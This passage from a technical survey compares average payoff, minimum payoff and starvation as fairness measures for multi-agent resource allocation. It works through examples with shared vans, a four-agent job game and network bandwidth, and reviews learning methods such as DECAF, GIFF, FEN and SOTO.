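# Average payoff, minimum payoff and starvation as fairness measures for autonomous agents that share resources

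## What the three measures count

Resource allocation in a multi-agent system means dividing something scarce, such as trips, charging slots, bandwidth or computing time, among vehicles, robots, software programs or the people who depend on them. Researchers commonly judge the result by one of three measures. Average payoff is the agents' total gain divided by the number of agents. Minimum payoff is the gain of the agent that gained least. Starvation is a failure to serve demand, regardless of gains, and it occurs when requests go unfilled or an agent waits too long. The same division can be the best by one measure and the worst by another.

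For example, three passenger groups might share a small fleet of driverless vans and together want more trips than the vans can make. A central program, the dispatcher, collects the requests and assigns the trips. Kumar and Yeoh (2025) describe the general form of this arrangement in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*. Each agent reports how much it values the options open to it, and a central arbitrator picks a combination that stays within the available supply. The agents here are the passenger groups, but the same formulas would measure something different if they were applied to drivers or districts. Kumar and Yeoh score one simulated ride-sharing fleet twice, once for passengers and once for drivers.

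### Definitions

Average and minimum payoff depend on how much each agent gains from the resource, while starvation depends on how much of the resource each agent wants. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) formally separates the two, with a utility function for what a resource is worth and a need function for how much of it an agent needs.

Let xᵢ be the amount that agent i receives, dᵢ its demand (the amount it asks for or needs), and zᵢ its payoff, the value it gets from its share over the period measured. Its unmet demand uᵢ is dᵢ − xᵢ, or zero if it receives everything it wanted. With n agents, the measures are:

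| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average payoff | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n |
| Minimum payoff | the smallest of z₁, z₂, …, zₙ |
| Total unmet share | (u₁ + … + uₙ) / (d₁ + … + dₙ) |
| Worst unmet share | the largest of u₁/d₁, …, uₙ/dₙ |
| Never-served count | the number of agents with xᵢ = 0 |
| Longest wait | the longest run of consecutive rounds in which any one agent gets nothing |

The last four are all versions of starvation. Papers on rationing often use the fill rate, which is the fraction of an agent's demand that the planner satisfies. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) is one example. The worst unmet share is one minus the lowest fill rate.

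Average payoff reflects a concern for the total value that the resource produces. With a fixed number of agents, the average and the total rank allocations in the same order, and many authors treat both as measures of efficiency rather than fairness. Minimum payoff reflects a concern for whoever ends up worst off. Under the maximin rule, the dispatcher chooses the allocation in which the worst-off agent gets the most. Tampubolon and Boche (2021), in *Welfare Measure for Resource Allocation with Algorithmic Implementation*, note that economists call the two principles utilitarian and Rawlsian, the latter after the philosopher John Rawls. They add that maximising the average can come at the expense of some agents, and that maximin can considerably reduce the total.

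Starvation covers both need and continuity of service, which can vary separately. The unmet shares and the never-served count measure unmet need, regardless of what the resource is worth to the agent in money or time. The longest wait measures continuity of service. For example, a group that gets all its trips for the month in the first week has its demand met in full but then goes three weeks without a van.

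### Twelve trips for three groups

Suppose the vans can make 12 trips in a day. Group A wants 10 trips and gains $6 from each. Group B wants 4 and gains $3 from each. Group C wants 10 and gains $2 from each. Together, the groups want 24 trips, twice as many as the vans can make.

To maximise the average, the dispatcher gives each trip to the group that gains most from it, until that group wants no more. A gets 10 trips, B gets the remaining 2 and C gets none. The payoffs are $60, $6 and $0. No other division gives a higher total, because moving a trip from A to B would lower the total by $3 and moving one from B to C would lower it by $1.

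Under maximin, the dispatcher sets a minimum payoff and works out how many trips each agent needs to reach it. A minimum of $12 takes 2 trips for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. This uses all 12 available trips, so the dispatcher can't guarantee everyone more.

A third dispatcher might fill half of each group's requests, giving 5 trips to A, 2 to B and 5 to C. Since half of all demand must go unmet, at least one group must miss at least half of the trips it requested, so no allocation can reduce the worst unmet share below 50%.

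| Rule | Trips (A, B, C) | Payoffs (A, B, C) | Average payoff | Minimum payoff | Worst unmet share | Total unmet share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 10, 2, 0 | $60, $6, $0 | $22 | $0 | 100% (C) | 50% |
| Maximin | 2, 4, 6 | $12, $12, $12 | $12 | $12 | 80% (A) | 50% |
| Equal service rates | 5, 2, 5 | $30, $6, $10 | $15.30 | $6 | 50% (all) | 50% |

Each rule gives the best result only on its own measure. Which group has the strongest complaint also depends on the rule. Under maximin, no group is behind in payoff, but A loses 8 of the 10 trips it asked for. Equal service rates leave B with the lowest payoff, even though no group is behind in service. When the dispatcher switches from the highest average to maximin, the total falls from $66 to $36. This loss, as a fraction of the best total, is known in the literature as the price of fairness.

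Because B wants only 4 trips, its payoff can never exceed $12, and neither can the minimum. If the fleet doubled to 24 trips and served everyone in full, the payoffs would be $60, $12 and $20, and the minimum would still be $12. *Credit Fairness* (2026), on shared resource pools, warns of the same problem in a related worst-to-best comparison, where agents with consistently low demands score low under any mechanism. Leximin is the standard way to break the resulting ties. When the worst-off agents are level, it compares the second-worst-off, then the third-worst-off, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as the version Rawls himself endorsed. Leximin would rank the doubled fleet higher because the second-lowest payoff rises from $12 to $20.

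### Four versions of starvation

The final column of the table is 12 in every row because all three allocations leave 12 trips' worth of demand unserved. Any other allocation that uses every trip and gives no group more than it wants would do the same. When each trip serves one unit of demand, total unmet demand for these allocations is demand minus supply, however the trips are divided among agents. Total unmet demand can still show that vans are idle, and it can distinguish between allocations when some trips serve more demand than others, for example when one van picks up four people at a single stop.

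In that case, however, minimising total unmet demand favours people whose needs take the fewest resources to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* considers this as a reading of "distribution according to need" and finds it "more like a principle of efficiency than a principle of justice". A dispatcher that follows it may consistently do nothing for people whose needs take a lot of resources to meet.

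The worst unmet share does reflect who goes without, but it measures shortfalls as fractions of demand rather than as amounts, which is itself a choice. In the encyclopedia entry's example, one person needs another 1,000 kilocalories a day, a second needs another 500, and only 600 are available. Sharing in proportion to need gives them 400 and 200, so each still lacks 60%. The first person is then 600 short and the second only 300, which the entry describes as intuitively unfair to the needier one. Equalising the shortfalls instead would give them 550 and 50, leaving each 450 short.

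Equal shortfalls look much less attractive for the vans. Each group would be 4 trips short, so A and C would get 6 trips each and B, which only wanted 4, would get none. For a fleet, the fraction seems the better default, since it keeps a small customer from getting nothing while large ones are served. For food or medicine, the missing amount may matter more.

The never-served count is the easiest of the four to satisfy. Starting from the highest-average allocation, the dispatcher can move one trip from B to C, giving 10, 1 and 1. The count falls from one to zero and the average drops only from $22 to $21.70, although C still misses 90% of its demand. Whether the number of agents served should carry any weight is disputed. The philosopher Nicole Hassoun has proposed ranking policies partly by how many people they help. One reason to do so is that attending even slightly to someone's needs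 shows them respect. According to the entry on needs, however, an allocator may already show enough respect by properly considering everyone's claim, even if some people then get nothing.

### Comparing one agent's payoff with another's

Average and minimum payoff both assume that a payoff of 12 means the same thing for A as for C. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains why this assumption seems unavoidable. Without some comparison between people, we could not identify the worst-off person, as maximin requires, or say that some people's gains outweigh other people's losses, as utilitarianism requires. Social choice theorists have found rules that do not need comparisons of welfare in the narrow sense. Baccelli accepts those counterexamples but defends a revised, broader version of the claim that interpersonal comparisons are necessary.

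The two payoff measures depend on different comparisons. According to the encyclopedia's article on social choice, a sum requires comparable units, so that it is meaningful to say that A gains three times as much from a trip as C does. Maximin requires comparable levels, which make it meaningful to say that C is worse off than A.

Errors in the payoff data therefore affect the two rules differently. If someone recorded C's payoff in dimes, its $2 a trip would become 20, and a dispatcher that maximises the average would give C all 10 of its trips. Suppose instead that A's payoff includes a fixed subsidy of $30, regardless of how trips are allocated. This adds $30 to the total of every allocation, so the same allocation still has the highest average. But maximin no longer requires giving A any trips. The division 0, 4, 8 now yields $30, $12 and $16, so the minimum is still $12.

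The opposite can happen as well. Replace every payoff by its square root, on the view that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The order of the agents from worst to best off stays the same in every allocation, and so does maximin's choice. The averages become 3.40 for the allocation that used to be best, 3.46 for the maximin allocation and 3.70 for equal service rates, so the former winner comes last. (Transformations of this kind underlie alpha-fairness, a family of welfare formulas that runs from the total to the minimum.)

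Starvation measures avoid most of this because they count trips without converting them into dollars. The closest measure in social choice theory is the head-count rule, a simple poverty measure that counts the people whose welfare is below zero. It requires agreement only on where zero lies. For the never-served count, zero is the physical fact that no van came.

A measure of access is also easier to audit than a measure of reward. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) studies contests such as two riders wanting the same driver. It defines access fairness by how much agents differ in the fraction of contests they win, and reward fairness by how much they differ in average reward. Anyone with a log of the winners can compute access fairness. Computing reward fairness also requires knowing how urgent each trip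 was, which only the rider knows.

### Inflated demand

The starvation measures have a corresponding weakness because they treat stated demand as actual demand. Suppose the dispatcher fills the same share of each group's requests, and B asks for 10 trips though it wants only 4. Stated demand rises to 30 trips, so the dispatcher can fill 40% of each request, and every group gets 4 trips. B now has all the trips it wanted, while A and C have each lost one. The dispatcher's records show the same 60% unmet share for all three groups.

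Salamat and colleagues point to real allocations that were open to exaggerated requests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and allocated supplies based on needs that healthcare facilities reported themselves. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states might have requested more supplies than they needed. Computing clusters have the same problem. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) gives a counterexample to the honesty guarantee of dominant resource fairness, a rule for sharing several computing resources at once. In the counterexample, a user who inflates their demand gets three times as much as the other user, who gets less than they would have if both had reported honestly.

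Salamat and colleagues model a planner that visits agents one after another, without knowing their true demands and without charging them money. One kind of rule that makes honesty optimal is to fix a cap before the agent reports, then give the agent what it asks for up to that cap. An agent that wants less than the cap would only get trips it doesn't need by exaggerating, and an agent that wants more cannot get more than the cap by exaggerating. With a cap of 4 trips per van, honest reports give each of the three vans 4 trips, and the worst unmet share is 60%. That is 10 percentage points worse than equal service rates would achieve if every agent reported truthfully, and no better than the result of B's exaggeration, although the records are now correct.

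In the two-stage version of the model, Salamat and colleagues prove that, among rules that keep reports honest, a cap is best when receiving too much does the agent little harm. They also give a counterexample showing that a cap may not be best when excess does great harm. In their simulations, ignoring strategic reporting could lead to substantially larger losses than requiring a rule that keeps reports honest.

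Agents can also manipulate payoff measures where they report their own payoffs. If C claimed to gain $7 a trip, a dispatcher maximising the average would give it 10 trips. Under maximin, agents have a reason to understate their payoffs instead. If A claimed to gain only $2 a trip, equalising the stated payoffs would give it an average of four and a half trips a day instead of two. In practice, starvation measures are more vulnerable to false reports only where the dispatcher can observe payoffs, for example from fares, but has to ask agents about their need.

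### Averages over agents and averages over time

"Average payoff" has two easily confused meanings in the literature. Tampubolon and Boche average over agents. Kumar and Yeoh use the phrase for one agent's payoff averaged over time steps, as an alternative to its running total. Elokda and colleagues define efficiency by averaging over the two contestants in each round and then over all rounds, but they use each agent's own average over time for reward fairness.

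The difference appears once agents take turns. For example, two passenger groups, X and Y, might compete for one trip in each of ten rounds, where the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 0.

| Schedule | Average over agents and rounds | X's average over time | Y's average over time | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y alternate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 round |
| X wins rounds 1–5, Y wins 6–10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 rounds |
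| X wins every round | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 10 rounds |

The average over agents is the same in all three schedules, so it does not show that Y never gets a trip in the last one. Each agent's average over time does show this, but it is the same in the first two schedules.

Minimum payoff also depends on whether averaging over rounds comes before or after taking the minimum. Under alternation, the lower of the two long-run averages is 0.5, but each round leaves one agent with nothing, so the average of the round-by-round minimums is 0. Two papers could therefore report a "minimum payoff" of 0.5 and 0 for the same schedule.

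The same difficulty arises when chance decides who gets what. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021), which studies a planner facing uncertain demands, distinguishes the minimum expected fill rate from the expected minimum fill rate. If a coin toss decides which of two agents gets the only trip, each can expect half of its demand, so the minimum expected fill rate is 50%. But one agent always gets nothing, so the expected minimum fill rate is zero. The minimum expected fill rate suits a planner who cares about fair prospects, while the expected minimum suits one who cares about what people actually receive.

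None of these averages reflects the order in which service arrives. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) criticizes the usual payoff-based fairness measures, such as the Gini coefficient, for not capturing when agents receive their rewards. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore examines the gaps between each agent's successive wins. The longest wait is the largest of these gaps, counting any stretch before the first win or after the last as a gap.

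The wait in the van example ends after ten rounds only because the example has ten rounds. A scheduler can also make a job wait indefinitely. *Justitia* (2025), on scheduling programs built on language models, tests a rule that always runs the job with the least work remaining. The experimenters submitted one large job and then a new small one every second. The large job took longer to finish as more small jobs arrived, and a steady enough stream could delay it forever under that rule. Under the paper's proposed scheduler, the delay stayed bounded regardless of how many small jobs were competing.

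## One job shared by four agents

A small simulated game shows that the longest wait can get worse while the average and minimum payoffs both improve. Four software agents compete for one job over 100 steps. The agent that holds the job earns 1 per step, and the other three earn nothing. An agent can take the job only if the job is free when the step begins, so every handover takes a step in which nobody earns. Kumar and Yeoh describe three ways the game can go. One agent can keep the job throughout, earning 100 while the others get 0. The agents can swap after every paid step and earn about 50 in total. They can also take one long turn each and earn 24 each, for a total of 96.

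### Turn length

One formula, derived here from the rules of the game and not taken from a published result, covers all the turn-taking outcomes. Suppose each agent holds the job for k paid steps and then takes one unpaid step to leave it. A full cycle of four turns lasts 4(k + 1) steps and gives each agent k paid steps, so each agent earns 25k/(k + 1) over 100 steps. Between its own turns, an agent waits through the other three agents' paid steps and four unpaid steps, so its longest wait is 3k + 4 steps. The table assumes that every agent wants the job at every step.

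| Schedule | Total payoff | Average payoff | Minimum payoff | Worst unmet share | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent keeps the job | 100 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 100 steps |
| Turns of 1 paid step | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 87.5% | 7 steps |
| Turns of 4 paid steps | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 16 steps |
| Turns of 24 paid steps | 96 | 24 | 24 | 76% | 76 steps |

As turns get longer, average and minimum payoff both rise because fewer steps go to handovers. The worst unmet share falls for the same reason, but the longest wait grows. With turns of k steps, each agent loses 25/(k + 1) steps to handovers and waits 3(k + 1) + 1 steps, so halving the loss roughly doubles the wait. Lengthening turns from 4 steps to 24 means each agent loses 4 fewer steps to handovers but waits 60 steps longer.

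The right turn length depends on what the agents use the job for. If the job is a charging point and a robot's battery lasts 20 steps between charges, turns can last at most 5 steps, which gives each agent a payoff of about 20.8. Short turns don't help a program that only needs its results by the end of the period.

With n agents, turns of k steps and h unpaid steps per handover, each agent holds the job for a fraction k/(n(k + h)) of the time and waits (n − 1)k + nh steps between turns. If handovers took no steps, single-step turns would give each of the four agents a payoff of 25 and a wait of only 3 steps, and the measures would agree. They conflict in this game only because handovers use up unpaid steps.

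The payoff formula is exact only if the period ends when a cycle does. For turns of 9 steps, the formula gives each agent 22.5, but 100 steps hold exactly ten such turns. Two agents therefore get three turns and earn 27, while the other two get two turns and earn 18. This minimum is lower than the 20 from turns of 4 steps. With long turns, the minimum depends heavily on when the period ends.

### A fairness weight in the dispatcher's choice

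A person who knows the rules can work out the best schedule on paper, but a dispatcher that learns by trial and error has to discover that leaving the job empty for a step can be worthwhile, even though that step pays nobody. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) presents a training method for such problems and tests it on the job game, which it calls JobAlloc. Each agent learns a Q-value for each available action, which is an estimate of the payoff the agent will eventually collect if it takes that action. The dispatcher then chooses the feasible combination of actions with the highest total Q-value.

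To include fairness, the dispatcher instead maximises (1 − β) × payoff + β × fairness. The weight β ranges from 0, where only the total payoff counts, to 1, where only fairness counts. In the main experiments, fairness is the negative variance of the agents' accumulated payoffs, so more equal payoffs score higher. After each step, the training program credits every agent with a share of the change in variance, which the agent can calculate from its own payoff and the average.

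The effect of the weight β is easiest to see with a dispatcher that looks only one step ahead. Suppose one agent has earned m and the others nothing. The variance is then 3m²/16, and it rises by 3(2m + 1)/16 if the same agent earns 1 more. With β at 0.2, a step that earns the agent 1 scores 0.8 minus a fifth of the rise in variance, and a step in which no agent earns anything scores 0. Earning 1 more scores slightly above 0 after 10 steps (0.01) and below 0 after 11 (−0.06), so the agent's first turn ends after 11 steps. DECAF's estimates take later steps into account, so its turns can be longer.

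Kumar and Yeoh try three versions:

- In the joint version, each agent learns a single estimate of the weighted sum, so changing β means training again.
- In the split version, it learns payoff and fairness separately, and an operator can change β while the system runs.
- The fair-only version takes an existing payoff estimate as given and learns only the fairness part.

For the split version, they prove that raising β never reduces the immediate fairness gain, provided the estimates are perfect and the dispatcher looks one step ahead. Their experiments show the same tendency with longer foresight. A later account of the method, *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2026), adds information about accumulated payoffs to the formal description of the game's state. Without this information, an agent that could see only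 whether the job was free could not tell whose turn it was.

Variance is zero when no agent has earned anything, so the first payoff makes the fairness score worse, and agents trained to reduce variance may learn to avoid useful work. Kumar and Yeoh counter this by starting episodes with small random payoffs. In JobAlloc, they also multiply past payoffs by 0.995 at every step, so that older earnings count for less. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) gives two reasons for this kind of discounting: people also give less weight to distant events, and the set of situations that the program must learn about stops growing with the length of the period.

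Discounting also makes a payoff measure depend partly on timing. Under four long turns, every agent earns 24, but by step 100 the first agent's discounted payoff is about 15.5 and the last agent's is about 22.6. With single-step turns, all four discounted payoffs would be within 1 of each other. A fairness score that uses discounted payoffs therefore rates short turns modestly higher than long ones, which the undiscounted minimum does not.

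### Total and minimum payoff in four games

Kumar and Yeoh compare DECAF with two older methods, FEN and SOTO, in several games. Job is the same problem on a 7-by-7 grid, where agents must also travel to the job. In Matthew, ten agents collect resources, and each success makes an agent larger and faster. In Plant, five agents gather three types of resources, and each is rewarded when it completes its own required combination of them. Each cell below gives the total payoff, then the minimum.

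| Method | JobAlloc | Job | Matthew | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, joint | 96.28 / 21.79 | 88.43 / 16.99 | 140 / 3.64 | 101.72 / 16.61 |
| DECAF, split | 95.81 / 22.21 | 88.63 / 18.13 | 108.1 / 8.86 | 99.38 / 15.98 |
| DECAF, fair-only | 96 / 22.71 | 61.68 / 13.13 | 85.5 / 5.09 | 94.89 / 15.74 |
| FEN | 99.89 / 0 | 94.88 / 0 | 47.39 / 0.36 | 13.31 / 0 |
| SOTO, alpha-fair | 94.42 / 3.49 | 0 / 0 | 42.77 / 1.66 | 42.57 / 3.62 |
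| SOTO, Gini | 90.92 / 10.62 | 80.57 / 4.9 | 43.02 / 1.69 | 43.84 / 4.08 |

In JobAlloc, FEN reached almost the highest possible total, but its minimum was 0 because one agent kept the job nearly all the time. DECAF's fair-only version had a total only about 4% lower and a much higher minimum, 22.71, close to the 24 that perfect scheduling allows. However, a total of 96 leaves only four unpaid steps. With so few handovers and nearly equal pay, some agent must go more than 60 steps in a row without the job. None of the five scores that Kumar and Yeoh report for each game measures this wait.

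The conflict between total and minimum payoff is larger in Matthew. The joint version has a total of 140, or an average of 14 per agent, with a minimum of 3.64. The split version has a lower average of 10.8 but a higher minimum of 8.86. The two versions also use different fairness weights here, 0.2 and 0.5, so these results do not show that one design is inherently fairer than the other.

In Plant, the joint version has both the highest total and the highest minimum, so the two measures need not conflict. Kumar and Yeoh also find that the payoff-maximising solution in this game is already close to the best by two other fairness formulas. An earlier version of Plant, from 2019, links the two measures by design. Each product needs one part from each of five agents, so the number of finished products equals the number of parts made by the least productive agent, and any extra parts from the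 others are wasted.

The SOTO result of 0 / 0 in Job shows the weakness of variance as a fairness measure. The agents never earned anything from the job, so their variance was zero, the best possible score.

In a fifth game, the dispatcher gives one resource per step to one of five agents. It values the agents differently, from 0.2 for the first to 1.0 for the fifth, and fairness depends on how often each agent receives the resource. The joint version reached a total of 58.31, and its worst-off agent received the resource in 16% of steps. A plain rota would do better on both measures, with a total of 60 and a minimum of 20%, so the joint version's lower scores reflect imperfect learning rather than a necessary trade-off.

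### Objectives and learning methods

The table therefore compares learning methods as well as objectives. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) designed FEN to equalise payoffs, although its result in JobAlloc looks like that of a dispatcher that maximises the total. FEN's agents choose their own moves without a dispatcher. Each agent has a controller that decides, every 25 steps in the job game, whether the agent pursues its own payoff or follows one of several other learned behaviours.

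In the job game, the controller's reward is ū/(0.1 + |u/ū − 1|), where u is the agent's average payoff per step so far and ū is the mean of those averages across agents. The top of the fraction rewards using the job, and the bottom penalises any agent whose average is above or below the mean. If all four agents have earned 24 after 100 steps, each gets a reward of 2.4. If one agent has kept the job throughout, that agent gets about 0.08 and the others get about 0.23.

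FEN applies this reward during the game as well as at the end, so the timing of the agents' earnings matters. Halfway through a game with four long turns, two agents have earned 24 each and two have earned nothing, so each agent's reward is about 0.22. With single-step turns, the rewards at the halfway point are between 0.57 and 0.89, although the agents have earned less in total.

Jiang and Lu also trained agents directly on the average payoff and on the minimum payoff. Their job game used a 5-by-5 grid and episodes of 1,000 steps. The last two columns of the table below show the fraction of steps in which the worst-off and best-off agents, respectively, held the job.

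| Training goal | Job in use | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own payoff | 96% | 0 | 0.88 |
| Average payoff | 84% | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Minimum payoff | 47% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Minimum plus a small weight on the average | 63% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| FEN's reward | 90% | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Agents that trained on the minimum ended with a lower minimum than FEN's agents, and agents that trained on the average used the job less than purely selfish ones. Jiang and Lu explain that an individual agent struggles to improve a number that depends on everyone's behaviour. Training on the minimum also failed when one program controlled all four agents. The job was in use only 12% of the time, and the minimum was 0. A poor minimum can therefore mean either that the designers chose the wrong objective or that they chose the right one and training failed.

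FEN's results vary widely between research teams. Jiang and Lu report a minimum of 0.18 in their job game. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, report 0.03 for FEN in a game with the same description, and Kumar and Yeoh report 0 in both of their versions. In Jiang and Lu's Matthew game, FEN had a higher total than selfish agents (830 against 791) and a far higher minimum (79 against 1). In Kumar and Yeoh's Matthew game, FEN did badly on both total and minimum.

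Part of the difference comes from how the older methods, FEN and SOTO, were adapted. Kumar and Yeoh's games require a dispatcher to enforce limits on resources, while FEN and SOTO let agents act independently. In the better-performing adaptation, the agents choose one after another in random order, and the program blocks options that others have taken. Kumar and Yeoh gave the older methods five times as many training steps as DECAF, but this does not remove the mismatch. They also selected the DECAF models in the table using a score based mostly on variance, a measure the older methods had not trained on.

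*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) introduced SOTO in response to FEN, objecting that FEN's measure of inequality does not guarantee efficiency. SOTO agents first learn to increase their own payoffs, then to increase a welfare score that rewards both equality and higher payoffs. In the Matthew experiments, the Gini version of SOTO beat FEN on both total payoff and equality. Zimmer and colleagues called the job game an "easy artificial domain" and put most of the results from that game in an appendix.

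The Gini formula sorts payoffs from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With the weights that Kumar and Yeoh use (1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8), letting one agent keep the job scores 12.5, single-step turns score about 23.4 and four long turns score 45. The schedule with long waits scores highest, as it does on minimum payoff.

### Getting an agent to give up the job

Formulas that reward both equality and higher payoffs create a new difficulty in the job game. Under variance, another paid step for the leader makes the score worse, which gives the dispatcher a reason to end the turn. Under the Gini formula or alpha-fairness, any agent's gain improves the score, even if that agent is already far ahead, while an empty step doesn't improve it. A dispatcher that compares immediate gains will therefore leave the job with its current holder, even if fairness is its only objective.

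Kumar and Yeoh encountered this problem with GIFF, their general incentives-based framework. GIFF needs no extra training. It takes the Q-values that agents have already learned for their own payoffs and adjusts them before the dispatcher chooses. The first adjustment, the fairness gain, never favours leaving the job. It is the amount by which the fairness score would rise if the agent's payoff grew by its Q-value and nobody else's changed.

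The second adjustment, the advantage correction, asks how much fairness would improve if someone else got the resource. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate the fairness gain if the current agent gets the resource.
2. Calculate the average gain if each of the other agents that could use it got it instead, and subtract this from the first figure.
3. Multiply the difference by how much better the action is for the current agent than its worst option.

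The dispatcher then multiplies the result by a second weight, δ, and adds it to the fairness gain. A leader's correction is negative, so holding the job becomes less attractive.

For example, suppose one agent has earned 20 and the other three have earned 4 each. Holding the job adds 1 to an agent's payoff, and leaving it adds 0. The fairness score is the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, which is alpha-fairness at alpha 1. The leader's fairness gain from holding the job is ln(21/20), about 0.049, and each of the others would gain ln(5/4), about 0.223. The correction is therefore −0.174. If only fairness counts, the leader leaves the job once δ exceeds 0.28, because 0.049 − 0.174δ is then below zero.

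In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments with alpha-fairness, a δ of about 0.1 was enough for nearly optimal results. With the Gini formula, the correction had a noticeable effect once δ reached about 0.3. Kumar and Yeoh found good settings by trying combinations of the two weights, and gave the dispatcher no information about the game's length. As δ rose, fair behaviour appeared at lower values of β.

With the Gini formula and high values of both weights, the agents overshot the best solution and settled into simple turn-taking. Kumar and Yeoh's benchmark for turn-taking is a total of 50, against 96 for the best equal solution. Both the average and the minimum payoff are therefore poor, since each agent earns about half of what it could. But turn-taking cuts the longest wait from 76 steps to 7, so it would be better for the robots with short-lived batteries.

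The minimum payoff is an especially poor guide for such step-by-step decisions. Under four long turns, the fourth agent starts earning only at step 76, so the minimum is 0 for the first 75 steps of an excellent schedule. More generally, Kumar and Yeoh prove for GIFF that when two or more agents are tied for last, raising the payoff of any one of them leaves the minimum unchanged, so every individual fairness gain is zero. For DECAF, they describe the minimum as hard to learn and add extra credit for the agents with the lowest payoffs. A designer may therefore want to judge the finished system by its minimum but train it on a different measure.

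### Measuring how much would have to move

FEN had a variance of 1,840 and a Gini score of 12.6 in JobAlloc, but it is hard to tell from either number how to reduce the inequality. Nguyen and colleagues propose the Minimum Reallocation of Excess, which is in the same units as the payoffs. They describe it as the smallest amount that would have to move from over-served to under-served agents to restore near-equality. Payoffs within a tolerance band around the average count as equal. With a band of 10% and an average of 24 paid steps, for instance, the band would run from 21.6 to 26.4. The measure also identifies which agents fall outside the band, which a single inequality score does not.

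The formula does not quite match the description. It takes each agent's distance from the average, in either direction, and subtracts the width of the band. It then adds up how far each of these excesses is from the mean excess and halves the sum, which measures how unevenly the excesses are spread across agents. If two agents hold the job for 50 steps each and two get nothing, all four are 25 steps from the average. Their excesses are equal, so the score is 0, the same as for perfect equality, although 50 paid steps would have to move to equalise the payoffs.

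A more equal division can even raise the score. If one of the two agents with 50 steps gives 10 to an agent with none, the payoffs become 50, 40, 10 and 0, and the score rises from 0 to 10. This contradicts the paper's proposition that a more equal division of the same total never scores worse. Adding up only what agents hold above the average would avoid the problem, because that sum falls from 50 to 40. Nguyen and colleagues themselves suggest separating the parts above and below the average when direction matters.

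They use the measure to train agents, with a penalty that grows whenever the score exceeds a set budget. In their job game, they added this penalty to existing learning methods and compared results over 100 runs. With COMA, a standard method for training cooperating agents, the score fell from 17.58 to 10.46 and the minimum rose from 0 to 0.03 of all steps, while use of the job fell from 98% to 95%. With FEN, the score fell from 10.90 to 7.43 and the minimum rose from 0.03 to 0.05, with use of the job almost unchanged. Both methods improved, but an equal share would be close to 0.25, so the worst-off agent still got very little.

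The results were the opposite for WQMIX, another standard method. The penalty version used the job 78% of the time instead of 35%, but its score worsened from 0.05 to 9.08 and its minimum fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Agents that moved at random had a nearly perfect score of 0.06 and used the job only 16% of the time. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, low inequality is easy to achieve when little work gets done. Like the payoff averages, the score does not depend on the order of service.

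## Devices sharing a network and computing power

In communication networks, an engineer may want a compromise between maximising the average payoff and maximising the minimum (maximin). Suppose three links form a chain, and each can carry 12 megabits per second (Mbps). Three devices each send data over a different link, and a fourth sends data over all three. The devices are the agents, and each device's payoff is its data rate. Every Mbps given to the fourth device takes one from each of the others. A dispatcher that maximises the average therefore gives the fourth device nothing and the others 12 Mbps each, for an average of 9. Under maximin, all four get 6 Mbps.

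Neither result is attractive. The first cuts off a device because of its place in the network, and the second takes 18 Mbps from three devices to give 6 Mbps to another.

### Alpha-fairness and proportional fairness

Under alpha-fairness, the dispatcher maximises U(z₁) + … + U(zₙ), where U(z) = z^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or ln z when α = 1. The economist Anthony Atkinson studied this family of functions in 1970 to express aversion to inequality. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses alpha-fairness to train agents and describes its use in networking to divide bandwidth among users.

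The formula is easiest to read through the value of one more unit. An extra unit for an agent with payoff z adds about z^(−α) to the score. At α = 0, it counts the same for everyone. If one agent has a third of another's payoff, an extra unit for the poorer agent counts three times as much at α = 1 and nine times as much at α = 2. (For α above 1 the scores are negative, but higher is still better.)

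In the chain, the dispatcher raises the long-route device's rate until one more Mbps for that device is worth only as much as the three Mbps that the others would lose. That rate is 12/(1 + 3^(1/α)) Mbps.

| α | Long-route device | Each short-route device | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
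| Very large | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The case α = 1 is proportional fairness. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) traces it to rate control in telecommunications and defines an allocation as proportionally fair if the agents' percentage gains and losses from switching to any alternative add up to zero or less. Switching from 3, 9, 9 and 9 to equal rates would double the long-route device's rate and cut each of the others by a third, so the percentages add up to zero. Equal rates are not proportionally fair, because switching from them to 3, 9, 9 and 9 would cut the long-route device's rate by 50% and raise each of the other three by 50%.

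Proportional fairness also maximises the product of the payoffs, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If any agent's payoff is zero, the product is zero, so the dispatcher gives every agent a positive payoff whenever it can.

### Weights that depend on rank

Two other formulas weight agents by payoff rank instead of payoff size. Let z₍₁₎ be the lowest payoff, z₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on.

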